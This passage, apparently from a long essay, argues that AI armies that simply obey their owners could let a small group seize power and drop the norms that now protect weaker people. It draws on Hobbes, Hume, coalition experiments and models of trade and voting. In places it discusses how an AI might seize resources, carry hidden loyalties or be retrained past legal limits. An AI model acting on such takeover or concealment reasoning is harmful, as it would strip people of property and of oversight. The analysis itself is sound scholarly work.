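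AI would also change what a powerful party consists of. In the past, a warlord with power 13 led thousands of people. Suppose he had power 1 himself and each of his twelve commanders also had 1. He could remove nobody without the commanders, and each of them would ask what would happen to him after the victory. Machines that simply obey have no share to lose, so they would have no such concern. If they replaced the commanders, one person would hold all 13 units, and nobody would be left who might desert him out of self-interest. The commanders in this example are as selfish as their leader, so this is a separate issue from whether a soldier or an AI system would refuse an immoral order.

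Rulers also have to pay their commanders, often with land taken from other people. A ruler with an AI army that needed no pay would not have this reason to take land, though he would also lose one reason to hesitate. The change would help people only if he didn't want the land for himself.

### Whether an owner would fear his own AI

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, applied the jungle model to an AI's own choices. He considers a very capable AI that starts with no power and wants only to make paperclips. People worry that such an AI will seize every resource on Earth to do so. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialise in a task, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power.

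That specialist would pursue its own goal and soon become stronger than its creator. It could then take the creator's resources, and the creator would make no paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresees this will not switch the specialist on. It may still create AIs that do research, since they have no power to take anything. Gans concludes that such a paperclip AI would stay weak and have to trade for what it needed.

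He defines a new AI as dangerous if it has different interests from its creator, wants more than the creator and everyone weaker hold combined, and is more powerful than the creator. If any of these conditions is false, the creator can switch it on safely.

Obedient AI removes the conflict of interest between an owner and his AI. An owner who is sure that his machine army will obey him has no reason to leave it switched off, so Gans's argument doesn't protect everyone else from him. Under that argument, an owner who doubted his AI's obedience would hold back, but only if he also understood the risk and could safely wait.

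Gans's reasoning applies much better to human partners. Suppose five owners consider building a single army of obedient machines. Whoever commands it will have different interests from the other four, may want what they have, and will be stronger than all of them. By that reasoning, they should refuse to build it unless they can divide the command so that none of them can use the army alone. But each owner might build a smaller army for himself, and they would be back to comparing strengths of 3, 4 and 5.

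Gans also points out that an AI might gain power by improving itself while keeping its original goal. It would then not need a specialist it couldn't trust, and Gans's reassuring conclusion would fail. A ruler who bought more machines for an army he already controlled would be in much the same position.

### How foragers dealt with bullies

People in small societies without governments have united against would-be rulers. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that nomadic foragers had ambitious men among them but were equal because everyone else combined to keep those men down. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the many dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

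People usually began with gossip and ridicule. If a man still gave orders or took more than his share, they might ignore him, shun him or move camp without him. In extreme cases they killed him. Boehm draws on an account by Richard Lee, who lived with the !Kung of the Kalahari. A man named Twi had killed three people, and the community ambushed him in daylight. As he lay dying, all the men shot poisoned arrows into him. After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility and his relatives had no single killer to take revenge on.

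The case meets nearly every condition in the models. Twi was dangerous to any one person but far weaker than the whole camp, everybody knew what he had done, and anyone might have been his next victim. Every hunter also owned a weapon that could kill the strongest man in the camp, and could use it while that man slept.

The record of egalitarian foragers may overstate how well coalitions stop would-be rulers, because anthropologists classify a society as egalitarian partly on the grounds that nobody in it has taken over. On the Pacific coast of North America, where people could store and guard large catches of salmon, many foraging societies had nobles and slaves. Once one family could control the food that others needed, the others often failed to prevent hierarchy. A monopoly on advanced AI would be more like control of a salmon river than like owning a bow, which any hunter could make.

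### Groups in the laboratory

If people naturally unite against thieves, letting them form groups should reduce theft. The philosopher Robert Nozick expected something like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where people without a state join protective associations that guard their members and eventually grow into a minimal state.

Smith, Skarbek and Wilson tested the idea in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012). They gave each player a stock of a commodity to use for earning money, plundering other players, or protecting against plunder. Bart Wilson had studied a similar setting with Benjamin Powell in *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles* (2008), where players without a state could also produce, steal and protect. In the main version of the 2012 experiment, players could form groups and pool what they had, while in the comparison version they had to act alone.

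Allowing groups to form did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse, probably because a group with enough pooled resources to deter raiders also has enough to raid others. Each group formed for safety gives outsiders a reason to form their own, and the resources used for defence and attack no longer earn anything.

The result is a reason not to assume that coalitions will be defensive. It is weaker evidence about whether a coalition could stop one dominant player, because the experiment compared conditions with and without groups and did not test a coalition against someone who already had nearly half of all the power. Players in a laboratory also have little time to build trust, whereas the !Kung had known one another all their lives. But the owners of the leading AI companies and the governments that oversee them are rivals, and they may trust one another less than the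 laboratory players or the !Kung did.

### Why an early coalition may not form

Even people who would all gain from uniting need to know whom to unite against. A would-be taker is safest if everyone underestimates his power until he acts. Troops and tanks are hard to hide, but a company may run its most capable model for months where only its staff can see it. Overestimating someone's power is also dangerous, because a coalition may attack a party who could not have taken anything, or frighten him into striking first.

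In Gans's version of the jungle, an AI that starts with nothing has to rob the weakest people first, because it needs their resources to become strong enough to rob anyone stronger. If a taker had to grow this way, each robbery would warn the others, and they could stop him most easily at the beginning. A company that grew through sales and investment would give no such warning, because its customers and investors would hand over their money willingly.

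Coalitions also take time to form. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. The powers of central and eastern Europe did not combine successfully against him until 1813. They could recover from their earlier defeats because no single battle made France's lead permanent. If someone's power doubled every year, the same eight-year delay would leave him 256 times as strong as when the others first had reason to worry.

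Many people may prefer to let others take the risk of opposing a seizure. Suppose that a hundred owners would each lose 100 units if a seizure succeeded, and that joining a coalition against it costs each owner 1 unit and reduces the chance of success by half a percentage point. An owner who joins would gain only 0.5 units in safety, less than the cost, so he stays out. But his joining would be worth 50 units to the whole group, and if everyone joined, each would gain 50 units at a cost of 1. With only three owners the problem would be much smaller, since each would know that the defence failed without him. The owners who can most easily organise are therefore the few at the top, who have the least need to include anyone else.

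A taker can make matters worse by paying people to stay out of the coalition. In theory they should refuse, for the same reason that the member with 5 should refuse the party with 10, but people often take the money because they value the next few years more than the distant future or think they will be the exception. After Austerlitz, Napoleon gave Hanover to Prussia. Less than a year later he was at war with Prussia and broke its main armies in one day, while its Russian allies were too far away to help.

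*Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by William Wohlforth and colleagues, examined whether states united in time to stop one of them from dominating, across eight systems of states and more than 2,000 years. It found no general tendency towards a balance of power, and one state often came to dominate the rest. Difficulty in governing conquered territory sometimes limited the dominant state, but AI administrators might remove that difficulty.

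One of the clearest failures of a coalition happened in ancient China. For more than a century, advisers urged the other kingdoms to ally against Qin, the strongest of them, while Qin offered separate deals to any that would stay out. The alliances kept forming and breaking up. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another. On its chief minister's advice, the kingdom of Qi sent the others no help and made no preparations for war. According to the historian Sima Qian, the minister had taken gold from Qin. Qi was the last of the six to be attacked, and its king surrendered without a fight when Qin's army arrived.

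## Norms that hold only when needed

Qi had helped none of the other kingdoms, so none was left to help it. If all six of Qin's rivals had treated an attack on one as an attack on all, even when Qin offered them gold, Qin might never have conquered them. Premise 5 of the argument is that people break such rules once doing so benefits them.

A norm is a rule that people in a group follow partly because they expect others to follow it too. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's more exact definition, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), is that a social norm exists if enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect most others to follow it, and they must believe that most others think they ought to follow it. A norm can therefore exist even when nobody is following it.

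Two very different kinds of norm hold only when needed. A norm kept while useful is a rule the strong follow only as long as it serves them. A mine owner who can't replace his engineers may treat them well for decades, then stop once he can replace them. A norm deferred until needed is a rule nobody follows yet but people expect to take effect when the need arises. Many people seem to believe in something like this for AI, expecting its owners to share the wealth if others come to need it.

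Both kinds of norm could fail when a controlling group stops needing anyone else. The group would drop a norm it had kept only for its usefulness. A deferred norm would be due to take effect for the first time, with no record of anyone having kept it, and the people who had to give something up would also decide whether the time had come.

### What property rules are for

Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, argues that rules of property exist only because they are useful. He tests this by imagining situations in which they would have no use. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would divide things up, because anyone who lost something could easily replace it. People already treat air this way. The rules would also be pointless if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. In a famine or a shipwreck,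 people may take whatever keeps them alive, whoever owns it. Property rules are useful in ordinary life, where goods are fairly scarce and people are fairly selfish. The philosopher John Rawls later called these conditions the circumstances of justice.

AI-enabled abundance resembles the first of these situations, except that Hume assumes everyone has plenty. In an automated economy, the owners could have plenty, as in his golden age, while their neighbours had nothing, as in his shipwreck. The owners would have little use for a rule that protected small holdings, though their neighbours would depend on it. Hume suggests that hungry people who forced an equal division of bread in a famine would do no wrong. That would give the neighbours a good argument for taking a share of the owners' goods, but the owners would have machines guarding them.

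Some things would also stay scarce amid abundance. Hume notes that a country with more land than its people can use, but very little water, might have property in water and none in land. Similarly, people in a world full of cheap goods would still care who owned land and energy, and an owner with open-ended projects would want them too.

His most relevant case is a species of rational creatures living among us, too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice, and they would have no property rights against us. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted. He writes that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". People facing a group with obedient machines would be in roughly this position.

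A few lines later, Hume gives a reason to doubt that the strong would treat the weak gently. He says Europeans were so much stronger than the native peoples they met that they were tempted to see those peoples as such creatures, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". If he is right, a sense of humanity did not protect the weaker side in his own example.

He also imagines people who could each supply all their own needs and had no dealings with anyone else. He thinks such a person would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, because restraint would serve no purpose. In his account, justice spreads from families to societies and then between societies as people come to deal with one another. He doesn't discuss a party that stops dealing with others because its machines can supply everything, but by the same reasoning, justice would probably shrink again.

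### Hobbes's Fool

A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes had considered someone who sees no reason to keep promises that don't benefit him. Hobbes calls this person the Fool in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). The Fool accepts that breaking an agreement is unjust, but asks whether it might still be reasonable, especially when the gain is large enough that he no longer has to worry about "the power of other men".

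Hobbes answers that the Fool is miscalculating. Without a government, nobody is strong enough to survive without allies. Someone who says it is reasonable to cheat his allies can keep them only if they misjudge him, and he can't count on that. If he prospers anyway, he was lucky, which doesn't make his choice reasonable. Hobbes adds that a rebel can't reasonably expect to win the throne, and that if he does win it, he teaches others to do the same to him.

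The first half of this answer assumes that the Fool needs allies, but a group with obedient machines would not need any. The worst penalty Hobbes threatens is expulsion from society, which would do little harm to a self-sufficient group. His point about rebels teaching others works only if someone else could later become strong enough to copy them. Even his rule that people must treat one another as equals rests on their refusal to make peace on any other terms. Hobbes in effect assumes that the Fool will always be within the power of other men, and he says very little about what to do if that is false.

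Hobbes argues that a man who clings to things he doesn't need, but others do need, is to blame for the war that follows. This fits a very rich group well, but it works as a warning only if everyone else is able to fight.

### Gauthier's answer

David Gauthier gave the Fool a more ambitious answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that people do better if they are disposed to keep agreements with others who will keep theirs, even when they could gain by cheating, because others can partly detect this disposition and choose their partners accordingly.

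Suppose that cheating an honest partner is worth 1, a deal that both sides keep is worth 2/3 to each, going without a deal is worth 1/3, and being cheated is worth 0. A fraction *r* of people are trustworthy. Two trustworthy people recognise each other and make a deal with probability *p*. A cheat fools a trustworthy person with probability *q*. Being trustworthy then pays better than being a cheat if

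*p* / *q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half of all people are trustworthy, they have to recognise one another at least three times as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth are, they have to do so at least 11 times as often.

The result changes when one party can do nearly as well alone. If going without a deal is worth 0.65 to an owner instead of 1/3, a deal adds less than 0.02. The ratio then has to exceed 21 instead of 2, even if everyone else is trustworthy. If a deal adds nothing, no ratio is high enough. Gauthier's argument gives people a reason to be trustworthy partners, so it doesn't apply to an owner who can make everything he wants and has no need for partners.

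Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage leaves out animals and people born with severe disabilities. Critics, including Martha Nussbaum in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), treat this as a sign that justice can't rest on mutual advantage. They are probably right about what people owe one another, but Gauthier's theory could still correctly predict when the strong will stop keeping the rules.

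### People who keep rules that don't pay

Most people were brought up to keep certain rules and feel bad if they break them, so they don't work out which crimes they could get away with. At the end of the *Enquiry*, Hume discusses a "sensible knave" who is honest in general but cheats when it's safe. Hume admits that he has no argument likely to convince such a man, but he thinks decent people feel an aversion to treachery that profit can't outweigh.

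In one of the best tests of this, Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. Each wallet contained the supposed owner's email address. Staff contacted the owner 40 per cent of the time when the wallet held no money, and 51 per cent of the time when it held about $13. In three countries the researchers also tried wallets with about $94, and staff reported 72 per cent of those. People were more honest when there was more money to take, perhaps because keeping it would have made them feel more like thieves.

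That counts against the view that norms last only while they benefit the people who follow them. It's also better evidence than the behaviour of the students in List's experiment, because the staff didn't know that anyone was studying them. But the staff lived in societies where nearly everyone thinks keeping a lost wallet is wrong, and each of them was dealing with one named owner. A ruler deciding whether to renew a food programme would not be dealing with a named person or holding that person's property.

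Internalised norms also depend on who holds them. When nearly everyone in a society cares about its rules, officials and neighbours will punish the few who don't, even when doing so harms their own interests. A controlling group of 25 would have no such majority around it, and its members would have won a contest that probably favoured the ruthless. People can also sincerely keep a rule but apply it only to their own kind, like the many colonists who seized native land but would never have stolen a neighbour's horse.

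### The argument from pensioners

Pensioners are physically weak, do no paid work and own a great deal, yet younger people don't rob them. Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, takes this as a reason for hope about a different danger, in which AI systems with their own goals come to do most of the work. In his scenario, they own property and sell their labour, while humans live on capital and government payments. The systems could easily take what humans have, but he expects them to refrain, partly because they would inherit human customs and partly because they would want a stable legal order. Each system would also eventually become obsolete, so it would not want to establish a norm of robbing the obsolete.

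Obedient AI has no property of its own to protect, so the argument has to apply to its owners instead. An owner who leads today may fall behind in ten years, and might then be glad of a rule that the strong leave the weak alone.

One critic objected that Barnett had overlooked a collective-action problem. If it takes many robberies to destroy a norm, each robber can tell himself that his own makes no difference and that he may as well rob before others do. Barnett replied that the law deals with individual thieves, but that taking the wealth of everyone over 90 would be a collective decision, and the people making it would have to ask what happens when they turn 90. This is a good reply, and it applies even better to a small group of owners, since each would know that his choice mattered. But a small group can agree on an exception to the norm much more easily than a whole society can.

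Other critics pointed out that young people have reasons to spare the old. They hope to retire, they love their parents, and they would have trouble organising a mass robbery. These reasons apply less to owners of obedient machines, who don't live on a wage that stops when they grow old, may feel no affection for people outside their own families, and could have the machines do the organising.

The argument can be written as a condition. An owner who cares only about himself spares the weak if

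*G* < *d* × *w* × *s* × *L*,

where *G* is what he would gain by taking everything they have, *w* is the chance that he will one day be weak himself, *L* is what he would then stand to lose, and *d* discounts that loss because it lies in the future. The remaining term, *s*, is the chance that the precedent spreads, or more exactly how much his taking now raises the chance that someone robs him later. If the next strong group would rob him whatever he did, *s* is zero and his restraint buys nothing.

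In the table, the gain is always 1. The worker has 10 to lose in old age. The owner from the earlier example has 999 units and would gain one more by taking what keeps everyone else comfortable. All the other figures are invented.

| Who is deciding | *d* | *w* | *s* | *L* | Right-hand side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker tempted to rob pensioners | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.25 | Spares them |
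| Very rich owner with close rivals | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 999 | 50 | Spares them |
| The same owner, once his rule is secure | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 999 | 0.25 | Takes |
| Owner with rivals who expects two more centuries of strength | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 999 | 0.1 | Takes |
| Owner with rivals and a clear line between "us" and "them" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 999 | 0.5 | Takes |

The second row is more encouraging than the critics allow. A very rich owner has much to lose and little to gain, so even a modest chance of becoming weak should make him careful. Abundance therefore strengthens the argument from pensioners, as long as owners can't be sure of keeping their power.

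Secure rule weakens this argument by reducing *w*. The argument works well for pensioners because nearly everyone who doesn't die young grows old. But the owner of a machine army would become one of its victims only if he lost control of it, and he would be spending heavily to prevent that.

Long life removes the most predictable kind of weakness. If medicine kept an owner healthy for centuries, his only worry would be losing power. Let *h* be his yearly chance of losing power and *i* his yearly discount rate. Then *d* × *w* equals *h* / (*h* + *i*). If he discounts the future at 3.5 per cent a year and has a one in 1,000 chance of losing power each year, the right-hand side is about 14 and he still spares everyone. If the chance is one in 100,000, it falls to about 0.14 and he takes from them. A more patient owner would be more careful, because he would give more weight to a loss of power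 that might be centuries away.

The clear line between "us" and "them" has the most historical support. Societies with strong property rights for some people have denied them to others for centuries:

- Slaveholders in the American South defended their own property fiercely. They tied slavery to race, so a white man who went bankrupt had no fear of the auction block.
- In England, a wife's earnings and most of her movable property belonged to her husband until the law began to change in 1870. No husband expected to become a wife.
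- Parents have long controlled their children's property and earnings. Every adult was once a child, but none will be one again.

In each case the rule could never exclude the people who made it, so when they took from those it did exclude, they set no precedent that threatened themselves. Barnett's argument is strongest where people can cross the line between the protected and the excluded. An owner of powerful AI might hesitate to dispossess everyone who doesn't own it, because he would join them if he lost his AI. He wouldn't have that reason to hesitate if the line ran between certain families, including his own, and everyone else, because losing his AI wouldn't move him across it.

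The English case is also hopeful, because men changed the law when only men could vote for Parliament. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt (2009) suggest that fathers came to care more about protecting their daughters than about keeping power over their wives. Children, too, have mostly depended on their parents' love. So affection can protect people whom precedent does not, but in these cases the people protected were relatives of those in power.

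The norm can also break down if people can foresee the last robbery. Suppose the owners expect technology to stop advancing at some point, after which nobody's power will change. The group on top at that point has no successor to fear, so it robs the others. The group before it can foresee this and expects to lose everything however it behaves, so it has no reason to hold back either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier group, back to the present one. Self-interested groups will keep the norm only if each thinks there may be another after it.

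### When one side has nothing to sell

Trade gives the strong a more immediate reason to respect property, because they profit from trade every year. The most detailed version of this argument also concerns AI systems with their own goals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose using the law to keep humans and such systems from attacking each other, by letting the systems own property, make contracts and sue.

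They begin without such rights. Each side can attack, aiming to disable the other for good, or leave it alone.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides would be better off with peace than with war. But each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to hear the case.

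Small contracts are different, since courts can enforce them. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep exchanging as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein point out that this works only if neither side knows which exchange will be the last. Even then, war remains possible, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack first.

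The two authors leave out discounting and remark that it would generally just mean more exchanges, which is true only up to a point. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. Two sides that trade every day could discount the future by nearly 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but if they traded once a month, they could discount it by only about 0.7 per cent a year.

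A controlling group whose machines obey it could take the AIs' place in the game. If other people have nothing the group wants to buy, each exchange is worth zero to the group, and no number of exchanges adds up to 5,000. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that in their own game, once humans have nothing to offer, the AIs do best to seize what humans own. Humans could sell land and minerals for a time, but the protection would end when the other side had bought them all, unless human work was still worth something.

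They think human labor might still be needed for longer than most people expect, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, losing $500 of work. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300, so she hires the accountant even though she is faster. Similarly, machines that are better than people at everything might leave some jobs to people because the machines' time is more valuable spent on other work.

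But machines can be copied, so a lack of chips or energy is more likely to limit them than a lack of time. Hiring people makes sense if chips are scarce, because people don't run on chips. But if energy is scarce, people compete with machines for it. Salib and Goldstein concede that AI systems would then do best to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

A rough calculation shows how hard that competition could be. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size, producing an average of 10 watts per square metre, would supply 20 kilowatts, enough to run about two large AI servers. If land for energy were scarce, each person's work would have to be worth more than two servers' work to justify using the land to grow their food. Salib and Goldstein reply that more powerful AI might end the shortage, for example by making fusion work, which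 would make chips the limit again.

The case for trade from comparative advantage also depends on owners always wanting more. An owner who has everything he wants can leave machines idle, so he can use a spare one for cleaning without giving up anything else. He wouldn't buy other people's labour, but he would also have little reason to take their property. An owner who keeps wanting more has a reason to trade with people and a reason to rob them, and his choice depends on whether their work is worth more to him than their land.

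Human owners might pay people for some things that an AI system would not buy, such as company or the prestige of a large human staff. These jobs would employ few people. If 10,000 owners each kept a staff of 1,000, about one person in 800 worldwide would have such a job.

As evidence that trade brings peace, Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research by the economist Saumitra Jha on Indian towns, which found less religious violence where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In medieval ports, Muslims had links to trade across the Indian Ocean that Hindus could neither copy nor seize. This fits the theory, since the Muslim minority was safest where it offered something nobody else could. But obedient machines could copy almost everything people now offer.

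But Jha also found that these ports remained more peaceful centuries after European ships had taken over the trade. The habits and institutions built around the trade evidently outlasted their original use. A norm kept because it is useful may therefore last for generations after it stops being useful, long enough for people to find another basis for it. In the ports, though, neither community could have destroyed the other without harming itself, and both kept doing ordinary business together.

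### Rules nobody has practised yet

People who expect the owners of AI to share the wealth it produces are relying on a norm that has never been tested. Elon Musk, for instance, has predicted a "universal high income" without committing himself or anyone else to paying for it. Many people may sincerely believe that sharing would be right, but none of them has seen whether an owner would do it when it was needed.

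Bicchieri and the economist Erte Xiao tested which of these matters more in *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009), using dictator games as List did. Before choosing, some dictators learned how generous or selfish earlier players had been, and others learned what earlier players thought people ought to do. Some learned both, with one pointing towards fairness and the other towards selfishness, and their choices followed what they expected other dictators to do. Once the researchers controlled for that expectation, dictators' beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect.

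The stakes were small, and a ruler might not care what other rulers did. But if the result carries over, the owners' agreement that sharing is right would have little effect until some of them began to share. The first few to decide would then have great influence. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act can change what a whole group does. Suppose that one of ten owners will share whatever the others do, another will share if at least one has, a third if at least two have, and so on. The first shares, the next follows, and eventually all ten are sharing. If the first owner is slightly less generous and waits for someone else to start, nobody shares, although the other nine are as willing as before.

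Owners would also have to agree on when the need had arisen. "If it comes to that" might mean 10 per cent unemployment or 50 per cent. An owner who doesn't want to pay can keep saying it hasn't come to that, and by the time nobody could believe him, he may be too powerful for anyone to make him pay. Turning the norm into law would settle when it applies, but Salib and Goldstein warn that coordinated legal change is slow and costly, and unlikely to appear by itself "at the moment of need".

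Deferred norms do sometimes take effect. In the First World War, many people in the countries that fought argued that if poor men had to risk their lives, rich men should at least give up their money. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that top rates rose much further in countries that raised mass armies than in those that didn't. The rich therefore paid when governments needed millions of ordinary people to fight, whereas the call to share AI wealth would come after armies had stopped needing ordinary people.

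Shipwrecks test a deferred norm more directly, because most people who know the rule of "women and children first" never have to follow it. On the *Titanic*, where the captain ordered it and officers enforced it, about three quarters of the women survived but only a fifth of the men. The *Titanic* was an exception. In a study of 18 disasters involving more than 15,000 people, the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson (2012) found that women were generally less likely to survive than men, though they did better when the captain gave the order. Crew members, who knew the ship and handled the lifeboats, survived more often than passengers.

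## Commitments made before power shifts

Women on the *Titanic* could rely on "women and children first" because officers stood at the lifeboats and enforced it. People who expect AI to end their leverage can demand more than a norm, such as a contract, a law or a share in the machines, while they can still strike, vote and revolt. But these are all promises about the future, so they face the commitment problem. A promise doesn't reassure people if whoever made it will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

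Suppose the owners of AI promise each person $20,000 a year forever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that promise is worth $400,000. If the owners will control all force in five years and can then stop paying, people can count on only the first five payments, worth about $87,000. Even if the owners are sincere, people would be unwise to trade away their bargaining power for money they may never receive. To deliver the full value within five years, the owners would have to pay each person about $92,000 a year, before they were rich enough to afford it.

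A rival state in this position might attack while it still could. Ordinary people rarely have that option, so they need a promise that will hold after they can no longer punish anyone for breaking it.

### The vote as a lasting concession

Acemoglu and Robinson, who modeled why nineteenth-century elites shared power, think extending the vote was a way to commit to future redistribution. An elite can stop payments to poorer people when the danger of revolt passes, but once poorer people are a majority of voters, they set the taxes themselves.

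An example shows when payments are not enough. Suppose an ordinary family earns 10 a year, the highest workable tax would bring it another 10, and a successful revolt would give it 15 a year. Each year's income counts for 0.9 of the previous year's. Revolt is then worth 150 in total. If the elite pays only in years when a revolt is possible, and those make up a fraction *f* of all future years, peace is worth

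100 + 10 + 90*f*,

which is the family's own earnings, this year's payment and the payments it can expect later. That exceeds 150 only if *f* is above 0.44. With the vote, the family gets 20 every year, worth 200, so it has no reason to revolt.

People who can often threaten revolt may be less likely to get the vote, because the elite has to keep paying them anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state instead of giving workers more power.

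Automated policing would push *f* towards zero. Peace on the elite's terms would then be worth 110, which is what people earn plus one payment. Anyone who foresaw the last opportunity for revolt should therefore refuse money and insist on something permanent.

In a model by Ova, a sharp fall in living standards makes revolt possible for only about four to nine years, until people get used to being poorer. This estimate depends on the sense of loss halving every 1.4 to 3.1 years. That range comes from research on happiness and may not apply to people who can't feed their children. If the estimate is about right, a group that could prolong negotiations for a decade might never have to concede anything.

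### What made European elites extend the vote

The threat of revolution is hard to measure because a government that gives way in time avoids revolution. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) therefore uses revolutions in other countries as a proxy. News of an uprising abroad can frighten rulers and encourage their opponents even if nothing has changed at home. In March 1848, the king of Denmark could follow the revolution's advance across central Europe day by day, and he promised reform to the crowd outside his palace before it turned violent.

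The two economists listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 major ones in their main tests. They left out each country's own revolutions. In some versions they gave more weight to events in nearby countries or in countries with a related language. They then asked two questions:

- How many men could vote? In 12 western European countries, one more revolutionary event elsewhere went with a rise of about two percentage points in the short run and about 30 in the long run.
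- When did governments pass major reforms? One more event raised the odds of a reform that year by 75 per cent. If a country normally had a 3 per cent chance of reform in any year, that would raise it to about 5 per cent.

The link between revolutions and reforms held when Aidt and Jensen tested whether liberal ideas spreading across the continent could have caused both. They allowed for shocks common to all countries in a given year and for the number of liberal writers in each country. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as everything they had controlled for to account for the link. The effect was stronger closer to each revolution, which fits their explanation. It was weaker but still present in a sample that added countries in eastern and southern Europe. The researchers report a similar link in sub-Saharan Africa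 between 1990 and 2007 in Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

This is good evidence that fear moved elites to share power, so there is more reason to worry about people losing the ability to frighten them. In Aidt and Jensen's theory, the elite can also use repression, and it extends the vote only if repression would cost it more than democracy. Suppose an elite gets 100 a year while it rules and would get 80 under democracy. With the same discounting as before, democracy would cost it 200 in total. The elite would extend the vote if repression cost 300, but would use repression if it cost 50. AI would make repression cheaper and give its owners far more to lose under democracy. The European data are consistent with this, since foreign revolutions did less to widen the vote in countries where incomes were more unequal.

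### Whether votes bind once machines enforce the law

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people is difficult once they have the vote and have formed parties. The example implies that the vote is worth more to people than revolt only if the chance of the elite cancelling it in any given year is below about 11 per cent.

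Several European countries would have failed that test. Aidt and Jensen record reversals in Italy, Austria, Spain, Portugal and Germany between the world wars, and in France from 1852 to 1869. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, and voters elected Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte president. He seized power with the army's help in 1851. As emperor he went on holding elections, but his officials pressed voters to choose approved candidates, so the vote lost most of its use. Elsewhere, elites often limited the vote's effect from the start by keeping an upper house that could veto laws, or an open ballot that made bribery easy.

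An election binds the loser because soldiers and officials start taking orders from the winner. If machines replace those soldiers and obey a defeated president personally, the winner will have no forces to command. But if the machines obey whoever lawfully holds the office, the result could be harder to defy than it is now, because no general could hesitate or change sides. Voters would have to decide whom the machines obey while human soldiers could still enforce that decision.

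Even a binding vote doesn't guarantee anyone an income. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy does not consistently reduce after-tax inequality, and that inequality tended to rise after democratisation where a few people owned much of the land. Concentrated ownership of machines might have a similar effect. Aidt found in *Democratization and the Size of Government* that western European governments spent more per head as more people gained the vote between 1820 and 1913, but that the effects varied greatly between countries.

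### Promises of income and the force behind them

People worried about AI have proposed many commitments besides the vote. Whether these would hold depends on who would enforce them once the AI's owners no longer need anyone else.

| Proposal | What could enforce it after the shift | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Widely held shares in AI companies | Courts, and powerful people who hold the same shares | The group cancels small holdings and keeps its own |
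| Taxes on AI, or public ownership | The government's own forces | Whoever runs the government keeps the money |
| Several independent AI suppliers | One supplier's machines resisting another's | Suppliers collude, or all answer to one ruler |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Nothing, unless people act on the findings first | The owner alters the AI after the audit |
| AI that respects legal limits on its owner | The AI's refusal | The owner retrains it or changes the law |

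*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) concludes that ownership of computing power and robots matters most. Because software is cheap to copy and the hardware that runs it is not, hardware becomes the bottleneck once AI can do every essential task, and its owners collect nearly all income. If wages fell from 60 per cent of all income to 5 per cent, the revenue from a 30 per cent tax on wages would fall from 18 per cent of all income to 1.5 per cent, while revenue from the same tax on capital would rise from 12 per cent to 28.5 per cent. The paper therefore favours giving everyone capital, or paying a basic income out of capital taxes.

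They also point out that a country which imports its AI may see the profits go abroad, which leaves its people no better off than if the AI had kept the money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal for open global investment would partly address this by letting people and governments anywhere buy shares in the companies developing advanced AI, and so profit from a technology they didn't control. A foreign government with a large stake would have less reason to sabotage the company, and the host government would anger many others if it seized the shares. But people need money to buy shares. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for ownership of American public stock, on a scale where 1 means one person owns it all. Unless somebody gave shares to the poor, open investment would mainly protect people who were already well off.

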